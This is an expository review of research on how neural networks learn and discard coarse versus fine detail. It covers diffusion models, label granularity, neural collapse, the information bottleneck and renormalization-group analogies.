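Diffusion models again learn small structures before large ones, an order that is easy to confuse with the order in which they generate structures. Favero, Sclocchi and colleagues (2025), in *How compositional generalization and creativity improve as diffusion models are trained*, trained diffusion models on strings from the random hierarchy model and checked which rules the generated strings obeyed. Models trained on few examples produced strings that followed only the rules for small groups of tokens. Models needed about m^(ℓ+1) examples to obey the rules at level ℓ. They learned the levels in the same order when they received fresh examples at every training step. In models trained on web text or photographs, the output also became coherent over longer distances during training.

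Researchers study the order of generation separately, in models that have finished training. In *A Phase Transition in Diffusion Models Reveals the Hierarchical Nature of Data*, Sclocchi, Favero and Wyart (2024) added noise to ImageNet photographs up to a chosen step of a 1,000-step process, then used a trained diffusion model to remove the noise and produce a new image. With little noise, details such as a leopard's eyes changed but the class stayed the same. Near the middle of the process, the probability of keeping the class dropped suddenly to almost chance. Even after that, parts of the original could survive in an image of something else. For example, a dog became a jaguar with the dog's paws and ears, and the armrests of a sofa took the shape of a car's headlights.

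They measured this by passing 10,000 original images and their regenerated versions through ConvNeXt, an image classifier, and comparing the activations layer by layer. In the early layers, which respond to local patterns, the similarity declined smoothly as the noise increased. The similarity of the output class scores dropped sharply around the middle of the noise range, and beyond that point similarity was highest in the early layers.

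Since generation runs from heavy noise to light noise, these results suggest that a diffusion model determines the class of an image before many of its details. But small parts of an image can persist at noise levels where its class does not, which complicates the usual view that heavy noise leaves only large-scale content.

The random hierarchy model explains why the class changes so abruptly. Sclocchi and colleagues calculated what an ideal denoiser, which knows all the grammar's rules, can infer from a noisy string. Let p be the probability it assigns on average to the correct symbol at one level. Using only evidence from below, the corresponding probability one level up is approximately

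p′ = [p^s + f(1 − p^s)(m − 1)/(mv − 1)] / [p^s + f(1 − p^s)],

where f = m/v^(s−1) is the fraction of possible groups of s symbols that the grammar allows. With 32 symbols per level, eight expansions per symbol and groups of two, f is 1/4. If p starts at 35% for the tokens, it rises at every level and reaches 97% after ten. If it starts at 25%, it falls to about 3% after ten levels, which is no better than guessing. The threshold lies at about 29%. On one side of it, neighbouring symbols correct one another's errors, because most combinations break the rules, and on the other side the errors spread. A small increase in noise can therefore make the class unrecoverable while hardly affecting what the denoiser knows about individual tokens. The threshold exists only if sf is less than 1, since otherwise even slight noise hides the class in a deep enough tree.

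### Changes in blocks

If the changes come from hidden symbols, tokens below the same symbol should change together. In *Probing the Latent Hierarchical Structure of Data via Diffusion Models*, Sclocchi, Favero and colleagues (2024) predicted that the groups of tokens that change together would be largest at the noise level where the class changes. At lower noise, the hidden symbols near the top of the tree survive, and at higher noise, different parts of the string change more independently.

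They tested this on Wikipedia text by masking some of the tokens and letting a diffusion language model fill them in. Changes were correlated over the longest distance, seven to eight tokens, when about 60% of the tokens were masked. With less masking, isolated words changed, and with more, the correlated stretches became shorter again. In images, which they divided into a grid of 49 patches, the correlation between changes peaked 60% to 70% of the way through the noising process.

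They also calculated that in random fields where nearby points are correlated but there are no hidden symbols, the range of correlated changes grows steadily until the noise is complete, without peaking earlier. The peak in text and images is therefore evidence of structure beyond correlations between neighbours. However, the comparison rules out only one kind of non-hierarchical data, and the experiments did not identify the hidden variables behind the blocks.

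*Diffusion Models and Concept Formation* (2026) interprets the noise level as a position in a hierarchy of concepts, like the trees built by Cobweb, an algorithm that sorts examples into nested categories. This interpretation goes beyond the experiments above, which compared an image's class with its parts but did not test whether "animal" survives more noise than "dog", as we would expect in a hierarchy of categories.

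### Word classes and exact words

In *Measuring Temporal Linguistic Emergence in Diffusion Language Models*, Lu (2026) followed LLaDA-8B, a diffusion language model, as it filled in masked words over 32 steps. Lu used probes on the model's final layer to predict the part of speech, broad semantic category and identity of each missing word.

| What the probe identifies | Accuracy at the first step | Accuracy at the last step |
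|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 57.9% | 60.2% |
| Broad semantic category | 59.8% | 62.3% |
| Exact word | 13.4% | 15.5% |

Lu describes this as a coarse-to-fine pattern, where "coarse" refers to broad classes of words, not longer stretches of text. But all three accuracies rose by only two or three percentage points, so the table gives little evidence that one kind of information appears before another. The broad labels also had the advantage seen in studies of category learning. The word probe had to choose among more than 3,400 words on average, and a third of the words in the test had never appeared in its training data. Even on words that had appeared, its final accuracy was 23.4%, far below the accuracy for broad labels.

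Another of Lu's experiments gives better evidence about timing. Lu masked a fifth of the tokens again partway through generation and let the model continue. Doing this at step 2 lowered final accuracy by 3.1 percentage points, almost entirely through errors on words that had not been masked again. Doing it around the middle lowered accuracy the most, by about 11 points, but nearly all of those errors were on the newly masked words. Early predictions therefore had more influence on the rest of the text than later ones. The passages were only 10 to 25 tokens long, so the experiment can't show whether the model forms the plan of a longer text first.

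Li, Shi and Yan (2026), in *When to Plan, When to Polish*, argue that standard diffusion language models have trouble forming such a plan because masking tokens individually leaves scattered fragments when the noise is high. Their method masks and fills in coherent groups of tokens at high noise, then returns to single tokens as the noise falls. In tests that included story writing, this method formed the outline of a text earlier.

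## What happens to detail the task does not need?

A network trained only to tell animals from plants does not need to distinguish canaries from robins. It may never represent the difference, in which case no probe can tell the two birds' activations apart. It may represent the difference with low variance, so that canaries and robins lie much closer together than animals and plants do. Or it may represent the difference without using it, so that a probe can easily detect it but it has no effect on the output.

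A detail can be easy to read from a network's activations even if it accounts for little of their variance. Suppose the average activations for animals and plants lie 10 units apart, and those for canaries and robins lie 0.1 apart in another direction. Suppose also that individual birds are normally distributed around their species average with a standard deviation of 0.01. The variance between the species is then a ten-thousandth of the variance between animals and plants. But a threshold halfway between the species is five standard deviations from each average, so a probe would make fewer than one error in a million. Only an intervention can show whether the network uses the difference.

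### Coarse labels and rare features

Hong, Cui and colleagues (2024) proved in *Why Fine-grained Labels in Pretraining Benefit Generalization?* that training on coarse labels can leave subclass features almost undetected. They assume two broad classes, such as cats and dogs, each with k subclasses, such as breeds. A typical picture consists of patches. Some contain a feature common to the whole class, such as the shape of a dog's ears, about as many contain a feature of the subclass, such as a poodle's coat, and the rest are noise. All features are equally strong and at right angles to one another.

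In the two-layer network, the random starting weights give every feature a small group of neurons that respond to it, and these groups are about equally strong at first. During training on the labels "cat" and "dog", a group grows when its feature appears in a picture. The ears appear in every dog picture but the poodle's coat in only one in k, so the ear group grows about k times as fast. Once the network can classify dogs confidently by their ears, the loss is nearly flat and growth almost stops. By then the response to the ears is of order log d, where d is the number of values in a patch, and the response to the coat is at most of order (log d)/k. The theorem assumes that k is large compared with log d, so the response to the coat is close to zero.

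Such a network classifies typical pictures correctly but often fails on hard ones, such as a close-up of fur with no ears in view. Training with breed labels removes the imbalance, because the coat appears as often as the ears among pictures of poodles. The network then learns both features and classifies the hard pictures correctly too.

This result comes closest to showing detail that the network never represents. In the networks trained on artificial grammars, the upper layers reached nearly the same state for synonyms. However, the proof only limits the size of the response and doesn't rule out that a probe could amplify what remains. It also assumes that the training set contains no hard pictures, which would give the network some reason to learn the coat. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption exaggerates the effect.

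Their experiments fit the theory, although they measured accuracy and not which features the networks had learned. They trained a vision transformer on ImageNet21k, a larger version of the standard ImageNet dataset, using labels from different levels of WordNet, and then fine-tuned it on the standard dataset's 1,000 classes. Finer initial labels gave better final accuracy. An earlier version of the work, *Towards Understanding the Effect of Pretraining Label Granularity* (2023), reports that initial training with about 1,000 coarse classes hardly helped, even though ImageNet21k has about ten times as many images as the standard dataset.

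The finer labels also have to be meaningful to help. In a test on photographs of living things in 11 broad groups, training first on biological subclasses reduced errors on the broad groups as long as there were fewer than about 1,000 subclasses. Beyond that the benefit declined, and randomly assigned subclasses gave the worst results of all the labelings compared.

### When finer labels get in the way

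In *The Advantage of Fine-Grained Training*, Pirovano, Milanesio and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of labels in much smaller networks. For each of four image collections (digits, Japanese characters, clothing and CIFAR-10 photographs), they split eight classes into two groups of four. They trained one network on the two groups and another on the eight classes, then added up the second network's probabilities within each group. Most of these networks had a single hidden layer, with 10 neurons for the simpler collections and 60 for CIFAR-10. The researchers repeated each comparison 30 times.

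Training with fine labels gave better accuracy on the two coarse groups than training with coarse labels when there were few training examples relative to the network's parameters, but worse accuracy when there were more. On the small datasets, both networks fitted the training examples almost perfectly, and the one trained with fine labels generalised better. On the larger datasets, the network trained with fine labels fitted even the coarse groups less well than the one trained with coarse labels.

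The trade-off arises because the fine loss equals the coarse loss plus a penalty for confusing classes within a group. Suppose a network is given an image of a cat and assigns probabilities of 0.5 to "cat", 0.3 to "dog" and 0.2 to "truck". Its fine loss is −ln 0.5, or 0.69. Its coarse loss for "animal" is −ln(0.5 + 0.3), or 0.22, and the remaining 0.47 comes from the confusion between cat and dog. With few examples, this penalty helps select among the many solutions that fit the data, but with many examples, it can compete with the coarse task for a small network's capacity.

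Whether fine labels help also depends on how the classes are grouped. If cats and dogs form one group and cars and trucks the other, separating the groups doesn't require a boundary between cats and dogs. If cats are grouped with trucks and dogs with cars, it does. Pirovano and colleagues call the share of unneeded boundaries "boundary redundancy". In their experiments with single-layer networks on CIFAR-10, fine labels consistently helped when redundancy was low and never helped when it was high.

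Redundancy could be measured exactly in artificial data, where points lay on eight concentric circles whose coarse labels alternated from one circle to the next. When each circle was its own subclass, redundancy was zero and the network trained with fine labels never did worse than the one trained with coarse labels. Mixing subclasses within circles raised redundancy to a maximum of 0.75 and reduced the benefit of fine labels. The pattern also held in convolutional networks, where the difference in accuracy stayed within about four percentage points either way. But in AlexNet, which had by far the most parameters, the advantage of fine labels shrank again as the number of parameters grew relative to the amount of data.

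These results show that representing the subclasses can reduce accuracy, but not whether the network with coarse labels represented them. Natural categories such as animals and vehicles have high redundancy, so Pirovano's results predict that fine labels would help little. Hong and colleagues found a benefit in this kind of hierarchy. The difference may be due to the size of the networks or to the hard pictures, which Pirovano's account doesn't cover.

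### Neural collapse

Training often continues after a classifier labels every training example correctly. The last-layer activations of each class then converge to their mean, and the class means approach equal distances from one another. Researchers call this neural collapse. This late stage erased the relations between classes in the ResNet-50 that Malashin and colleagues studied.

Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, measure the convergence by

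(1/C) Tr(Σ_W Σ_B†),

where C is the number of classes, Σ_W is the covariance of activations around their class means, Σ_B is the covariance of the means themselves, and † marks a pseudo-inverse. Tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The measure falls to zero as the variation within classes vanishes. If collapse were complete, a network trained on the labels "animal" and "plant" would give every animal in its training data the same last-layer activation, and canaries and robins would be indistinguishable there. The theories that predict complete collapse treat each example's activation as freely adjustable, as Zhao and Thrampoulidis did for contexts, and so leave out the similarities between inputs.

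Yang and colleagues tested how complete the collapse is by merging the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into five arbitrary pairs, such as "airplane or dog" and "cat or ship". They trained a ResNet-18 on the five labels until its activations formed five tight clusters. Each cluster still contained two smaller clusters that matched the original classes, and these were still there after 1,000 epochs.

To measure how much detail survived, they reduced the activations to two dimensions, split each of the five clusters in two with a standard clustering algorithm, and trained a linear probe on the full activations using the new clusters as labels. The probe reached 93% accuracy on the ten original classes, about the same as a network trained on all ten labels. They used the original labels only to match clusters to classes. The detail the task did not need was therefore still present in this network, at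 low variance.

The activations also formed the ten finer clusters early in training and moved towards five only later. This doesn't contradict the usual order from broad to narrow, because "airplane or dog" is not a natural broad category. Malashin and colleagues likewise found that random groups took much longer to learn than real ones.

### Squaring the experiment with the proof

In the proof by Hong and colleagues, all the subclasses share a feature that determines the label. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, airplanes and dogs have no obvious common feature that separates them from cats and ships, so a network has to recognise each separately to label them correctly. The experiment also has only two subclasses per class, too few for a bound of order (log d)/k to force the response to be small.

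For this second situation, Yang and colleagues analysed data that form four clusters, two for each label. The cluster centres are at right angles to each other, so clusters under the same label share no feature. They proved that gradient descent on a network with one hidden layer keeps the two clusters under each label apart.

With natural categories, networks lose some of the unneeded detail and keep the rest. When Yang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on the 20 official groups of CIFAR-100, bicycles blended with motorcycles, and crabs with lobsters. Buses, pickup trucks and trains remained separate from the bicycles and motorcycles, although all five belong to the same group. The subclasses stayed much more distinct when the same classes were grouped at random. Networks therefore seem to lose unneeded detail most readily when it distinguishes things that look alike.

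The data only partly explain the hidden clusters. Yang and colleagues found them in two image classifiers, ResNet and DenseNet, but not in a third, VGG. The strength of the effect also depended on the learning rate and on how strongly training penalised large weights.

Detail that is missing from the last layer may still be present in earlier layers. In *Deep Models, Shallow Alignment*, Du, Dai and colleagues (2026) used activations from trained vision models to match recordings of people's brain activity to the images they were viewing. Activations from intermediate layers improved the matching by 22% to 58% over those from the final layer. Du and colleagues attribute this to local detail that the final layers suppress. They compared layers on the test data, which may exaggerate the gain. The result also concerns differences between layers, not the order in which features develop during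 training.

### The information bottleneck

The information bottleneck is a general account of what a representation should keep. It uses mutual information, the average amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Let X be the input, Y the correct label and T the activation of a layer. The aim is to maximise

I(Y;T) − β I(X;T),

where β sets the price of information about the input. For example, take eight equally common species, four of them animals and four plants, with "animal" and "plant" as the labels. A layer that records the species carries 3 bits about the input and 1 bit about the label. A layer that records only the label carries 1 bit about each. With β = 0.5, the detailed layer scores −0.5 and the coarse one scores 0.5.

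Ordinary training includes no such penalty on information, but Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) claimed in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* that networks move towards this optimum anyway. They described a short fitting phase, in which information about the label increases, and a longer compression phase, in which information about the input falls. They argued that compression begins when the training error is small and the random choice of examples makes the weights wander, and that compression helps networks generalise.

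Saxe, Bansal and colleagues found in *On the Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2018) that none of these claims holds in general. According to a later review, *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020), Saxe and colleagues observed a compression phase with activation functions such as tanh, which levels off at both −1 and 1, but not with ReLU, which has no upper limit.

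A tanh neuron can appear to compress its input simply because its weight has grown. Suppose the inputs x are spread evenly between −1 and 1, the neuron outputs tanh(wx), and a researcher estimates how much information the output carries about x by sorting the outputs into bins 0.2 wide. With w = 1, the estimate is about 3.0 bits. With w = 100, nearly all outputs fall into the two outermost bins, and the estimate drops to 1.1 bits. If the activation function is ReLU instead, the same growth in the weight spreads the outputs over more bins and raises the estimate from 1.8 to 5.5 bits.

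A network without noise loses hardly any information in the strict sense, and I(X;T) can be infinite if the input varies continuously. Researchers therefore add noise or divide activations into bins, and the compression they measure depends on the amount of noise or the width of the bins. In the example where canaries and robins are 0.1 units apart, bins one unit wide would usually merge the species, while bins 0.01 wide would separate them. Researchers could therefore measure compression in a network like Yang's even though a probe can still recover the subclasses.

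### When the input determines the label

In *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios*, Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk (2018) identified different problems, which arise when every input has exactly one correct label, whether or not the network is noisy.

Most importantly for granularity, β no longer selects a level of detail. For every β between 0 and 1, the best representation keeps the label and nothing else. Raising β therefore skips intermediate stages, such as merging border collies with golden retrievers before merging all dogs. A representation can also be optimal without being meaningful. One that copies the label with some probability and is otherwise blank scores as well as any sensible grouping with the same amount of information. Finally, if a classifier makes no errors, all its layers carry full information about the label, so later layers can't trade prediction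 for compression.

Kolchinsky and colleagues demonstrated this on handwritten digits, using a network that passed its information through a noisy layer of two neurons. Without a penalty on information, this layer carried about 8 nats about the image (a nat is about 1.44 bits), but the digit's identity accounts for only 2.3. Most of the information was therefore detail the task did not need. This detail also contributed substantial variance, since the activations for each digit formed a spread-out cluster.

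A modified objective does allow intermediate levels of compression. In one run with this objective, the network put 1 and 7 in clusters of their own and merged the other eight digits. Other runs merged different digits. Pressure to compress can thus produce coarse categories that are not based on similarity.

### Where the dispute stands

Later experiments have found compression in some networks but no universal compression phase. Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell (2019), in *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks*, used better estimates of information and observed compression even with activation functions that don't level off. The amount varied greatly with the starting weights, and only compression in the last layer correlated with better generalisation. *Information Bottleneck* (2021) calculated the information exactly, using networks whose activations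 take a limited set of values. Networks with many neurons per layer showed no compression. *Information Bottleneck Analysis of Deep Neural Networks via Lossy Compression* (2023) also found no clear large-scale phase, and the number of fitting and compression phases seemed to vary between layers.

The evidence from language models is mixed. In *Learning is Forgetting* (2026), a model with 7 billion parameters first gained information about its outputs and then lost information about its inputs, as the theory predicts. A model with 1 billion parameters completed the first phase but then drifted slowly away from the optimum.

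The original dispute was about total information about the input, which can rise even while a network compresses the part the task does not need. Saxe and his co-authors found this in some cases in the 2019 version of *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*. When the input contained both relevant and irrelevant information, the hidden layers compressed the irrelevant part while fitting the task, not in a later phase. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) cites further work that found compression with ReLU in tasks of this kind. The evidence supports some selective loss of irrelevant detail, but not the two-phase account as a general law.

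The transformer architecture can also preserve detail the task does not need. *What do your logits know?* (2026) points out that residual connections add each layer's input to its output, so information tends to persist unless a later layer cancels it. A transformer could therefore plausibly contain detail it does not use. Pythia's delay in choosing between "is" and "are" showed that a model can leave even needed information unused for a time.

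### Small parts of a network can matter

Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024), in *Small Singular Values Matter*, give evidence that not everything small is unneeded, even if networks keep unneeded detail at low variance. They studied weight matrices in language models. The singular values of a weight matrix measure how strongly a layer amplifies different directions in its input. They sorted each matrix's singular values by size, set one tenth of them to zero at a time, and measured how much worse the model predicted text.

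Removing the largest tenth of the values always did the most damage, but in some of Pythia's matrices, removing the smallest tenth did more damage than removing a tenth from the middle. Staats and colleagues also removed the smallest values from BERT, which they fine-tuned to answer yes-or-no questions. Final accuracy hardly changed when they removed the values before fine-tuning, but it fell sharply when they removed them afterward. The fine-tuned model therefore relied on these values, although BERT could learn the task without them.

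A small singular value can belong to a direction in which the activations vary a lot, and the layer may need to dampen that direction. The experiment is therefore only indirect evidence about low-variance features, but it shows that small components can affect the output.

The effect of removing small singular values also depends on how the network was trained. Staats and colleagues found that removing the smallest 20% had a negligible effect on a small image classifier trained in the rich regime, but significantly reduced accuracy in a network trained in the lazy regime.

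### Removing weak detail from the data

One can also discard detail before training, so that the network has no chance to represent it. This always removes information or leaves it unchanged, yet Nguyen, Schwab and Ngampruetikorn (2025), in *Data coarse graining can improve model performance*, showed that it can improve predictions. They analysed linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of P input features, using N noisy examples. Let γ = P/N, let q be the fraction of features kept and η the fraction of the signal those features carry, and let S be the ratio of signal to noise. When qγ is less than 1, the expected error of ordinary regression, in multiples of the noise variance, is

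[(1 − η)S + qγ] / (1 − qγ).

The first term is the signal lost with the discarded features, and the second comes from estimating many weights from noisy data. Discarding features increases the first and reduces the second. The table applies the formula to one of the paper's settings, with 900 features, 1,200 examples and S = 4, where the true weights are spread evenly between −1 and 1.

| Features removed | Signal kept | Expected error |
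|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 3.0 |
| Weakest half | 87.5% | 1.4 |
| Random half | 50% | 3.8 |
| Strongest half | 12.5% | 6.2 |

Removing the weakest half of the features cuts the error by more than half, even though those features carry some signal. Part of this gain arises because ordinary regression performs poorly with so few examples. But removing weak features still helps when a penalty on large weights, tuned to its best value, controls that problem. Dropping the weakest 30% then lowers the error from 1.15 to 0.90. With the tuned penalty, removing features at random or starting with the strongest always makes predictions worse.

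All the features in this calculation have the same variance, so variance can't be used to decide which ones to remove. The weak features are weak only as predictors of this target, and they could be the strongest predictors of a different one. The calculation also assumes someone already knows which features are weak, and it covers linear regression with independent features, not deep networks.

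## Can renormalization say which details are safe to ignore?

Physicists use renormalization to decide which details to leave out when they describe a material made of many interacting atoms. They remove the finest details step by step and calculate how each removal changes the interactions among the remaining variables. They can ignore a detail if its effect on a chosen measurement shrinks with every step. Researchers have applied this idea to the layers, modes, training data and neurons of neural networks, and "coarse" means something different in each case.

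### A chain of magnetic spins

Mehta and Schwab (2014), in *An exact mapping between the Variational Renormalization Group and Deep Learning*, use a row of magnetic spins as their simplest example. Each spin v₁, v₂, v₃ and so on points up (+1) or down (−1), and neighbours tend to align. The probability of an arrangement is proportional to

exp[K(v₁v₂ + v₂v₃ + v₃v₄ + …)],

where the coupling K measures how strong this tendency is.

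To coarse-grain the chain, a physicist adds up the probabilities for both values of every second spin. Take v₂, which lies between v₁ and v₃. The sum over v₂ = ±1 of exp[Kv₂(v₁ + v₃)] is 2 cosh 2K if v₁ and v₃ agree and 2 if they differ. The spins v₁ and v₃ therefore behave as if they were direct neighbours with a new coupling K′, where e^(2K′) = cosh 2K. An equivalent form is

tanh K′ = tanh² K.

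A coupling of 1 becomes 0.66, then 0.35, then 0.11. After these three steps, the remaining spins are eight places apart in the original chain. Their correlations are exactly the same as before, although the description has only an eighth as many variables.

When K is 0, the spins are independent and coarse-graining leaves K unchanged, which makes 0 a fixed point. Near it, K′ is roughly K², so a small coupling quickly shrinks towards zero and is irrelevant there. Infinite coupling, where all the spins align, is also a fixed point. Near that point, the small probability that two neighbours disagree roughly doubles with every step, so even slight disorder is relevant there.

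Relevance also depends on what someone measures. Suppose the couplings along the chain alternate between 2 and 0.70. Summing out every second spin gives tanh K′ = tanh 2 × tanh 0.70, or about 0.58, the same as for a uniform coupling of 1. The two chains are therefore indistinguishable if someone measures only the remaining spins. Measuring direct neighbours in the original chains does reveal the difference, because neighbours agree 88% of the time in the uniform chain, but 98% or 80% of the time in the alternating chain, depending on the coupling between them.

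### Layers as coarse-graining steps

Mehta and Schwab's mapping concerns restricted Boltzmann machines, an early type of generative network. Each machine has a layer of visible units v for the data and a layer of hidden units h, with connections only between the layers. It assigns each combination of v and h a probability proportional to e^(−E(v,h)), and training adjusts the energy function E until the visible patterns are about as probable as they are in the data. The hidden patterns can then serve as training data for another machine stacked on top.

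The physicist Leo Kadanoff had proposed a renormalization method with a similar structure. It links the original spins v to a smaller set of new spins h through an adjustable function T(v,h), then sums over v. If the original arrangements have probabilities proportional to e^(−H(v)), setting T = H − E gives the hidden units the same distribution as the coarse-grained spins. For the chain, each layer contains every second spin of the layer below, so the coupling falls from layer to layer as calculated above. The mapping therefore coarse-grains the input, with depth as the scale. Mehta and Schwab also trained a stack of machines on a two-dimensional magnet, and suggested that deep learning may extract features by a generalised form of renormalization.

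The mapping holds for any energy function, however, so it doesn't determine what the hidden units preserve. Kadanoff's transformation counts as exact if e^T adds up to 1 over all values of h. If every hidden spin is an independent coin flip, regardless of v, then e^T is the probability of those flips and adds up to 1, even though the hidden spins carry no information about the magnet. A Boltzmann machine can't reproduce correlated data with such hidden units, because its visible units affect one another only through the hidden layer. But it is trained to reproduce correlations at every distance, while renormalization discards the short-range ones.

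In *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?*, Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick (2016) similarly objected that the accuracy of a renormalization scheme is defined only after someone has chosen which large-scale quantities it should preserve. This makes renormalization resemble supervised learning, whereas Boltzmann machines learn without labels. They added that the features people want in machine learning are usually not large-scale ones. Schwab and Mehta replied the same year that the mapping was valid and that their critics had misunderstood Kadanoff's procedure. Even a valid mapping would not show which details a network can safely drop, and Mehta and Schwab had already written that in classification, what is relevant depends on the task.

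In *Is Deep Learning a Renormalization Group Flow?*, de Mello Koch, de Mello Koch and Cheng (2019) trained a Boltzmann machine on arrangements of a model magnet and compared its single hidden layer with a single step of renormalization. Some of the quantities they measured differed between the two in important ways.

### Choosing what to keep

Koch-Janusz and Ringel (2018) proposed choosing the coarse variables that have the most mutual information with distant parts of the system. This resembles the information bottleneck, with those distant parts in place of the label.

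The chain with K = 1 shows how the criterion works. Two neighbouring spins can be replaced with a single two-valued variable in different ways. One option is to keep the second spin, which carries 0.15 bits of information about the spin three places further on. Another is to record whether the two spins agree, which carries no information about any spin further along. Both options halve the number of variables, but only the first preserves information about long-range behaviour. Koch-Janusz and Ringel studied model magnets by training neural networks to find variables that preserve this kind of information.

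Applying the criterion to a trained network is harder because it requires a notion of distance. Atoms have positions in space, but reordering the neurons in an ordinary layer doesn't change what the network computes. Greenspan and colleagues list several possible meanings of "nearby", including neighbouring words in a text, related items in a dataset and inputs that the network treats similarly. Each could lead to a different coarse description.

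Bayesian renormalization, introduced by Berman, Klinger and Stapleton (2023), doesn't need positions because it uses the amount of data as the scale. It relies on Fisher information, which measures how quickly a small change in a parameter becomes detectable as observations accumulate. For example, a fair coin has a Fisher information of 4 per flip, so n flips determine its probability of heads to within about 1/√(4n), which is 0.05 after 100 flips and 0.005 after 10,000. Probabilities of 0.50 and 0.52 are therefore practically the same at the coarser scale of 100 flips but distinct after 10,000. For a network, coarse-graining would mean ignoring changes to its parameters that can't be detected with the available data.

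In this scheme, removing data makes the description coarser and leads from a trained network back towards a random one. Training therefore runs from coarse to fine, the opposite direction to depth in Mehta and Schwab's mapping. But one can also argue that training discards detail, since a network has to ignore noise to generalise. The networks trained on artificial grammars both gained and discarded detail, becoming insensitive to synonym swaps as they learned to distinguish hidden symbols.

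Howard, Jefferson and colleagues (2024), in *Wilsonian Renormalization of Neural Network Gaussian Processes*, also point out that when data are used as the scale, the properties that stay the same as data are removed are the ones the network did not learn from the data. They add that, as far as they knew, this line of work had not yet produced a formula for how well a network generalises.

### Modes that the data cannot teach

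Howard and colleagues' own approach coarse-grains the function that a network computes. They studied Gaussian process regression, which describes infinitely wide networks in the lazy regime. The kernel of such a network splits the possible functions into modes, and the strength λ of a mode is the variance it has in the untrained network. With N noisy training examples and noise of variance σ², the network learns, on average, this share of the target's component along the mode:

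λ / (λ + σ²/N).

With σ² = 1 and N = 100, the network learns 98% of a mode of strength 0.5, half of a mode of strength 0.01 and 1% of a mode of strength 0.0001. Scale here means the strength of a mode, and the fine details are the modes too weak for the network to learn from the data.

The method removes the weak modes a few at a time, starting with the weakest. Since the data contain almost no information about them, they act on the remaining modes like additional noise. If the removed modes have a total strength of c, the noise variance becomes σ² + c. Suppose the example above contains 2,000 modes of strength 0.0001. Each is negligible on its own, but removing them all raises the noise variance from 1 to 1.2, and the network then learns only 45% of the mode of strength 0.01 instead of 50%.

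This formula assumes that the modes vary over the data like independent normal variables, and that each step removes much less variance than the current noise. If the size of a removed mode is related to the modes that remain, the added noise differs between inputs. Howard and colleagues tested this case with a kernel that could represent only multiples of x and x² − 1. The target was x⁵ − 10x³ + 15x, which is uncorrelated with both for normally distributed inputs. The standard theory predicts that regression learns nothing on average. Renormalization that removes the quadratic mode predicts a small negative slope instead, and regressions on simulated datasets of 100 points showed the same trend. With their settings, the predicted slope is at most 0.03 in size, while the target is typically about 11 in size.

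The method also roughly describes how error falls with more data. If the strength of the k-th mode is proportional to k^(−(1+a)) and the data contain no noise, the removed modes supply all the effective noise. The number of learnable modes then grows in proportion to N, and the error falls as N^(−a). This agrees with an earlier calculation by a different method.

In *Renormalization group for deep neural networks*, Peraza Coppola, Helias and Ringel (2025) added a step that physicists normally include, which is to rescale the modes that remain after others are removed, so that the coarse description has the same form as the original. This lets them tell whether a disturbance grows or shrinks. They studied an interaction between modes that is absent in an infinitely wide network with squared error, but arises when the width is finite or the loss differs slightly from squared error.

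The interaction is relevant, meaning that it grows as weak modes are removed. This growth follows a range of exponents, rather than the single exponent usual in physics, because the interaction links every mode with every other and its form changes with scale. For one choice of data in the paper, with a = 0.2, removing the weaker half of the modes multiplies the interaction's effects by between 2.6 and 5.3.

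More data nevertheless makes the interaction less important. The removal of modes stops at the weakest one the network can learn, and it stops sooner with more data because more modes are learnable. With a = 0.2, ten times as much data makes about 6.8 times as many modes learnable. A network of finite width should therefore behave increasingly like an infinitely wide one as its training set grows. In simulations of the model, renormalization predicted the error on each mode better than the Gaussian theory or a simple correction to it. It also gave adjustments to two settings that made a system with 500 examples match the errors of one with 1,000 on the modes they shared.

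Peraza Coppola and colleagues warn that the corrections fade slowly and could still be significant with any realistic amount of data. Their simulations use an idealised model with strong regularisation, not networks trained on practical tasks. Both studies calculate averages over possible training sets, so neither puts a bound on how much a removed mode could matter for a single input.

### Broader data and deeper layers

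A network may have to drop details when it learns about a wider range of things. In *Absolute abstraction*, Orientale Caputo, Seiffert and colleagues (2024) describe a hidden layer by a fixed number of binary features, ordered from broad to detailed. When the data broaden, the layer gains a new feature at the broad end and, because the number of features is fixed, loses the most detailed one. For instance, a representation of animals on Earth that expands to include animals from many planets might stop distinguishing whales from dolphins.

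They proved that repeating this step leads to a unique fixed point for any given amount of information in the layer. At this fixed point, the probability of a combination of features depends only on its most detailed active feature, and combinations with finer detail are less probable. The result requires adding broad features, because a layer that only loses features ends up either completely random or always in the same state.

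The researchers tested the prediction on stacked Boltzmann machines and on autoencoders, networks that compress an input and then reconstruct it. They broadened the training data from images of the digit 2 to all the digits, then added letters and clothing. Hidden layers generally came closer to the predicted distribution with more depth and broader data. But as the data broadened at a fixed depth, the Boltzmann machines first approached the predicted distribution and then moved away from it.

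Hidden units have no built-in order from broad to detailed, so Orientale Caputo and colleagues searched for the order that gave the best match. The experiments therefore support a prediction about a layer's statistics, but they don't show that the units placed at the broad end represent broad categories. The theory also doesn't predict which distinctions a network will lose, because the theory's fixed point is the same whatever the data are about.

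### Merging neurons in pairs

In *Scaling and Renormalization in Neural Networks*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied renormalization to the neurons of trained networks. They studied grokking, in which a network fits its training examples early but begins to generalise only much later. Their networks had 500 hidden neurons and learned to add numbers modulo 97 from half of all possible pairs. Across 30 training runs, accuracy on the other half rose fastest at epoch 145 and reached 99% between epochs 170 and 182.

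Neurons have no positions, so Chen and colleagues had to construct them. They treated the squared size of each neuron's weights as its spin and calculated how much changing one spin alters another's effect on the loss. This effect, called the coupling, is strong when two neurons respond to the same examples and affect the same outputs. They then arranged the neurons in a row so that strongly coupled ones were close together. The closest 2.5% of pairs had an average coupling 2.1 times that of the most distant 2.5%, so the row has some spatial structure, but distant neurons still interact considerably.

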